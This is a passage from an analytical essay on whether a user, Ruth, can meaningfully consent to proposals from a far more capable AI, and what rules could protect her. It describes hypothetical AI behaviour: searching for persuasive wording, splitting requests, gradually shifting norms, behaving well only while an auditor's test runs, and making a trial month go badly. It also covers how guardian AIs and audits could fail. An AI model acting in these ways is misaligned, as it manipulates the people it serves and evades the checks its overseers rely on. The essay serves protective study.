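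AI developers publish their own rules. In its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for targeted or scaled manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. A script written for Ruth alone is targeted, but that passage doesn't settle whether it is manipulation.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that an October 2026 revision left these principles unchanged. The new version makes human agency one of five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that this means making people better able to understand, choose and act for themselves. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, a model may help a user see that they might regret an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision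 they have already made.

That passage rejects acting on hypothetical or idealized consent when the model could ask the user. It does less to prevent steering, because the model still judges which considerations to raise and when. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they teach little about difficult cases. A request to Ruth that contained only true and relevant facts would be a difficult case.

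Users can also waive some of the protections. Users can explicitly override what OpenAI calls user-level principles, and the revision moved the duty to control and communicate side effects into that group. A system could first ask Ruth to turn off tiresome warnings about side effects, which sounds harmless, and then make its larger requests under weaker rules.

Newsroom America also reports a new default of following relevant social norms. Byrnes worries that an AI that sincerely follows norms but also wants a particular outcome might gradually shift the norms, perhaps without intending to, until they allowed that outcome. If most of Ruth's friends had let an AI run their finances, nudging her to do the same might look like ordinary good advice.

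Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. Its section on honesty, which Mowshowitz discusses in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, requires them to be non-manipulative. One reason it gives is that people will need to be able to trust AIs more capable than they are. But Anthropic acknowledges that training may not produce the behaviour it describes, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit the document. Ruth would need someone to test how the model she uses behaves in practice.

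### An asker with no preference

A different approach is to build a system that gives Ruth the relevant information without aiming for any particular answer. Its developer could score it the same whether she accepted or refused. Such a system would have no reason to search for wording likely to make her agree. Byrnes thinks the idea has considerable merit and fits people's intuitions about manipulation well.

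He rejects it because he doesn't think an AI can explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understands it. He thinks the most important use for advanced AI is to discover surprising truths, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people. For that he wants something like a disagreeable nerd, who notices where people are confused and keeps looking for better ways to correct them. Because people's beliefs affect what they want, an AI that influences their beliefs also influences their desires.

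A developer could try to reward the system for Ruth's understanding but not for her agreement. Someone else would write questions about what would happen under the arrangement, and the reward would depend only on how accurately she answered a random selection of them. The system would then have a reason to correct her if she thought she could cancel in a day when cancelling took two months. It would have just as much reason to correct her if she wrongly feared that it could spend her money on itself.

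Full marks still wouldn't settle how Ruth weighs the facts. In the earlier example with four facts, she agreed in only 11 of the 24 possible orders. A system with no preference has no reason to favour those 11, but it has to use some order. If it always began with the free evenings because they were easiest to explain, she would agree whatever came next. If it chose at random, her answer would depend on luck, with a 46 percent chance that she agreed. It could tell her that her answer seems to depend on the order and offer to go through the facts again, which is honest but might leave her more confused.

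The two aims are easiest to separate for plain facts. The claim that Ruth could cancel within a day is true or false whatever she decides. But believing that she would be better off with the arrangement is almost the same as deciding to accept it, so a system that tries to give her that belief is trying to get a yes, even if the belief is true. The developer could forbid the system to offer an overall opinion, but Ruth would then lose something people often want from an adviser. In Byrnes's example of AI safety research, the overall conclusion may be what people need to understand.

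An auditor could check for a preference by having the system explain the same arrangement to two groups of people. The auditor would tell the system that it will run the first group's accounts and that an unrelated company will run the second group's. Neither group would be told who the provider was. If 60 percent of the first group accepted and only 40 percent of the second, and the groups were large enough, the system probably had a preference. However, a system that recognised the test could behave well until it was over.

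### A second AI on Ruth's side

Ruth could also have her own AI read requests before she does. Bostrom and Shulman mention personal assistants that help people evaluate other AIs' arguments. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that such an assistant could keep up with a manipulator of similar ability. He describes a future in which automated systems look at most messages first and tell the recipient what effect the sender intended.

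Christiano thinks recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. Suppose an attacker writes many messages, predicts Ruth's reaction to each, and sends the one it expects to mislead her most. An assistant that predicts her reactions equally well can make the same prediction about the message that arrives, and can explain the likely error to her or block the message.

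He also gave a more formal version. Let *X* be what Ruth would conclude after ideal deliberation, and *X′* what she actually concludes. Her assistant is trying to estimate *X* but can observe only *X′*. If it has all the attacker's information, it can correct for how the message tends to push *X′*, and the attacker can't predictably shift its estimate of *X*. In the first example of a searching asker, a yes raised the chance that Ruth wanted a proposal only from 50 to 52 percent. An assistant that knew this could tell her that her inclination to agree was very weak evidence that she wanted the proposal.

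Christiano acknowledged that nobody has a definition of ideal deliberation, and that an attacker might know things about other people that the defender doesn't. His critic in the discussion worried about an AI that imitates an ordinary conversation about what people ought to do while steering it toward one conclusion. Christiano imagined an attacker that thinks of a few natural remarks and sends the one that most favours its conclusion. The assistant can see which conclusion each remark favours, but not the remarks the attacker discarded. Christiano expected the assistant to notice the pattern after a few messages.

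How soon the assistant would notice a slanted description depends on the facts. If half the facts about Ruth's arrangement favour it, an honest speaker that mentions facts at random will favour it about half the time. A speaker that draws two facts at random each time and sends the more favourable one will favour it three times in four. The second speaker is about 14 times as likely as the honest one to produce a given sequence of twenty remarks in which fifteen are favourable. But if three quarters of the facts favour the arrangement, an honest speaker would typically produce the same pattern. The assistant therefore has to know how good the arrangement is before it can tell whether someone is slanting the description.

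A rule could require the asker to hand over its discarded drafts, which would reveal this kind of selection. The rule wouldn't help if training had taught the asker to write the favourable remark straight away.

Christiano's argument is a problem for an assistant much weaker than the asker, because it will often see only a polite and truthful message. Even when it detects nothing wrong, the assistant can still help. It could look for options the request left out, such as free bill reminders, or rewrite the request in the standard form so that Ruth never saw the asker's wording. A stronger asker might predict the rewriting and plan for it, but that is harder than predicting Ruth alone.

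An assistant strong enough to match the asker could itself steer Ruth. Bostrom and Shulman describe a similar difficulty with "treaty bots", AIs that would enforce agreements between parties who distrust each other. The parties could build the bot together, but the weaker one might miss a flaw the stronger one hid in it. The weaker party could instead build the bot alone and let the stronger one inspect it, but might not be able to build a good enough one. People who want a guardian against a far more capable AI would be in the weaker party's position.

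Having several guardians helps only if they make different mistakes. If three guardians each miss 10 percent of manipulative requests, and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1 percent of those requests will get past all three. If the guardians are copies of one model, they will probably miss the same 10 percent, and three opinions will protect Ruth little more than one would. Guardians from different companies could also make the same mistakes if the companies trained them in similar ways. A company that sold both the guardian and the financial service would have a conflict of interest.

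Bostrom and Shulman suggest that people who can't check an AI themselves could each rely on an authority that can, and gain some confidence when separately checked systems agree. That could help Ruth, provided the authorities were really independent.

Filters have a drawback even when they work. Christiano's critic imagined one that treats unexpected opinions as signs of manipulation, which would discourage people from discussing an honest change of mind. If Ruth decided for herself that she wanted a quieter life, her guardian might try to protect her from that decision.

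### Protecting the no

Ruth's refusal is still informative even when the asker searches for a yes. In the example with the 52 percent figure, there was only a 9 percent chance that she wanted a proposal she refused, about the same as with an ordinary asker. This is a good reason to give her refusals extra protection.

Refusing should leave Ruth no worse off than if the system had never asked. This rule is easy to apply when she and the system are strangers, but harder when it has been managing her bills for free. Forcing it to continue forever would discourage anyone from offering free help. A more reasonable rule would let it stop once it has helped her get back to managing the bills as well as she used to.

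Limits on repeated asking have to be strict to have much effect. If Ruth had an independent 5 percent chance of accepting each request, and the system asked once a year, there would be a 40 percent chance that she accepted within ten years. A lifetime limit of two requests would reduce this to just under 10 percent, but it would also stop a system from offering a much better treatment to someone who had twice refused an older one. The rule could make an exception when the system can show that something important has changed, though the system would then have a reason to bring about the change.

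A ban on splitting requests has to work even if the system has no plan beyond the next step. One way is to keep a running total of the changes since Ruth's last full decision. Once the total passed some limit, the system would have to describe all the changes together and offer to restore the original arrangement. Someone would have to decide how much each kind of change counts, such as how many bill reminders equal one power of attorney. Three companies could also take one step each without any of them reaching the limit. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI now tells its models not to get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action, but these companies might not have coordinated.

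A rule could also put reversible steps first and require Ruth to reverse one. Three months into a trial, she would run her own accounts for a month before deciding whether to continue. She would then find out whether she could still manage without the system, and so whether she still had a choice, before making the arrangement permanent. She might have to pay a late fee and might find the month annoying. The system would also have an incentive to make that month go badly.

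### Interventions closed to consent

Some actions could remain forbidden even if the person agrees. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material, whatever anyone has agreed to. The Act now also bans systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Breaking either ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

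A persuasive system might get around the first ban by getting the person in the image to consent, but it gains nothing by persuading people under the second, which applies even with consent. This is the main advantage of banning an intervention whether or not people agree to it, and it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to recognize manipulation. Similarly, courts in most countries won't enforce a contract in which someone sells themselves into slavery, so a buyer has little reason to persuade anyone to sign one.

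For AI systems, an obvious candidate for a ban is any change to a person's mind that would remove their wish or ability to reverse it. Consent improperly obtained once could then determine all the person's later answers. The ban could be temporary, in line with Bostrom and Shulman's advice against making many permanent choices early.

The category would be hard to define, since it could also cover curing someone's depression. An exception for treating illness would help, but a system could then describe Ruth's reluctance to depend on others as an anxiety disorder. The person who decides what counts as an illness therefore has to be independent of the party asking for consent.

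### Reducing the difference in power

All these rules leave the system far more capable than Ruth. In *Consent across power differentials*, Kumar suggests that the only true solution may be to remove the difference in power as far as possible and make decisions jointly, though he doesn't believe anyone can remove it completely. He also asks how parties who start out unequal could work out together what joint decision-making should look like. A system that helped design its negotiations with Ruth could influence the design as skilfully as it influences her answers.

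Some kinds of power are easier to reduce than others. A rule could let Ruth see the system's records and predictions about her, which would reduce its information advantage. An interface could slow the system down. Ruth could negotiate alongside thousands of other customers, and together they could hire experts she couldn't afford alone.

Intelligence is much harder to equalize. Governments could stop companies from building AI systems far more intelligent than people. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for this until certain conditions are met. People could instead let AI systems make them more intelligent, but that would itself be a drastic intervention requiring consent, and they would have to give it while they were still less intelligent than the systems.

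A partial reduction could still help a lot, because fairly good prediction was much less effective than near-perfect prediction in the earlier calculation with 1,000 scripts. Even complete equality wouldn't end manipulation, since con artists often succeed against people as clever as they are, but Ruth would at least have a fairer chance of noticing it.

### Help that people want

Strict rules would also deny people some help they want. A frightened patient might refuse a treatment twice and then never hear about it again. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's version of this worry, that if a model follows instructions only literally, it fails to use its abilities where people need them most.

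The size of the loss depends on who is asking. In this example, Ruth receives 100 proposals, wants half of them, and accepts them at the rates from the earlier example. The assumption is that strict rules would block a third of her yeses to proposals she wants and nine tenths of her yeses to the others.

| Asker | Rules | Wanted proposals carried out | Unwanted proposals carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
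| Ordinary | None | 45 | 5 |
| Ordinary | Strict | 30 | 0.5 |
| Searching for a yes | None | 49.5 | 45 |
| Searching for a yes | Strict | 33 | 4.5 |

With the ordinary asker, Ruth loses 15 interventions she wants and avoids 4.5 she doesn't want. The rules are then worthwhile only if an unwanted intervention is more than about three times as bad as a wanted one is good. With the searching asker, she loses 16.5 and avoids 40.5, so the rules are worthwhile even if an unwanted intervention is only half as bad as a wanted one is good. The second result probably overstates the benefit of the rules, since a searching asker would also look for ways around them.

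Much of the burden of protecting people from dishonest systems would therefore fall on those who use honest ones. This may be unavoidable as long as nobody can tell the two apart, but making the rules depend on the stakes would reduce the burden. A bill reminder needs almost none of the rules, control of Ruth's savings justifies most of them, and a permanent change to her character justifies all of them.

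Another option is to apply the limits on asking only to the party that wants to intervene. Ruth could then raise the subject whenever she liked, although someone would have to check that the system hadn't been hinting at it. The frightened patient could still hear about the treatment from a doctor who had nothing to gain from the patient's consent.
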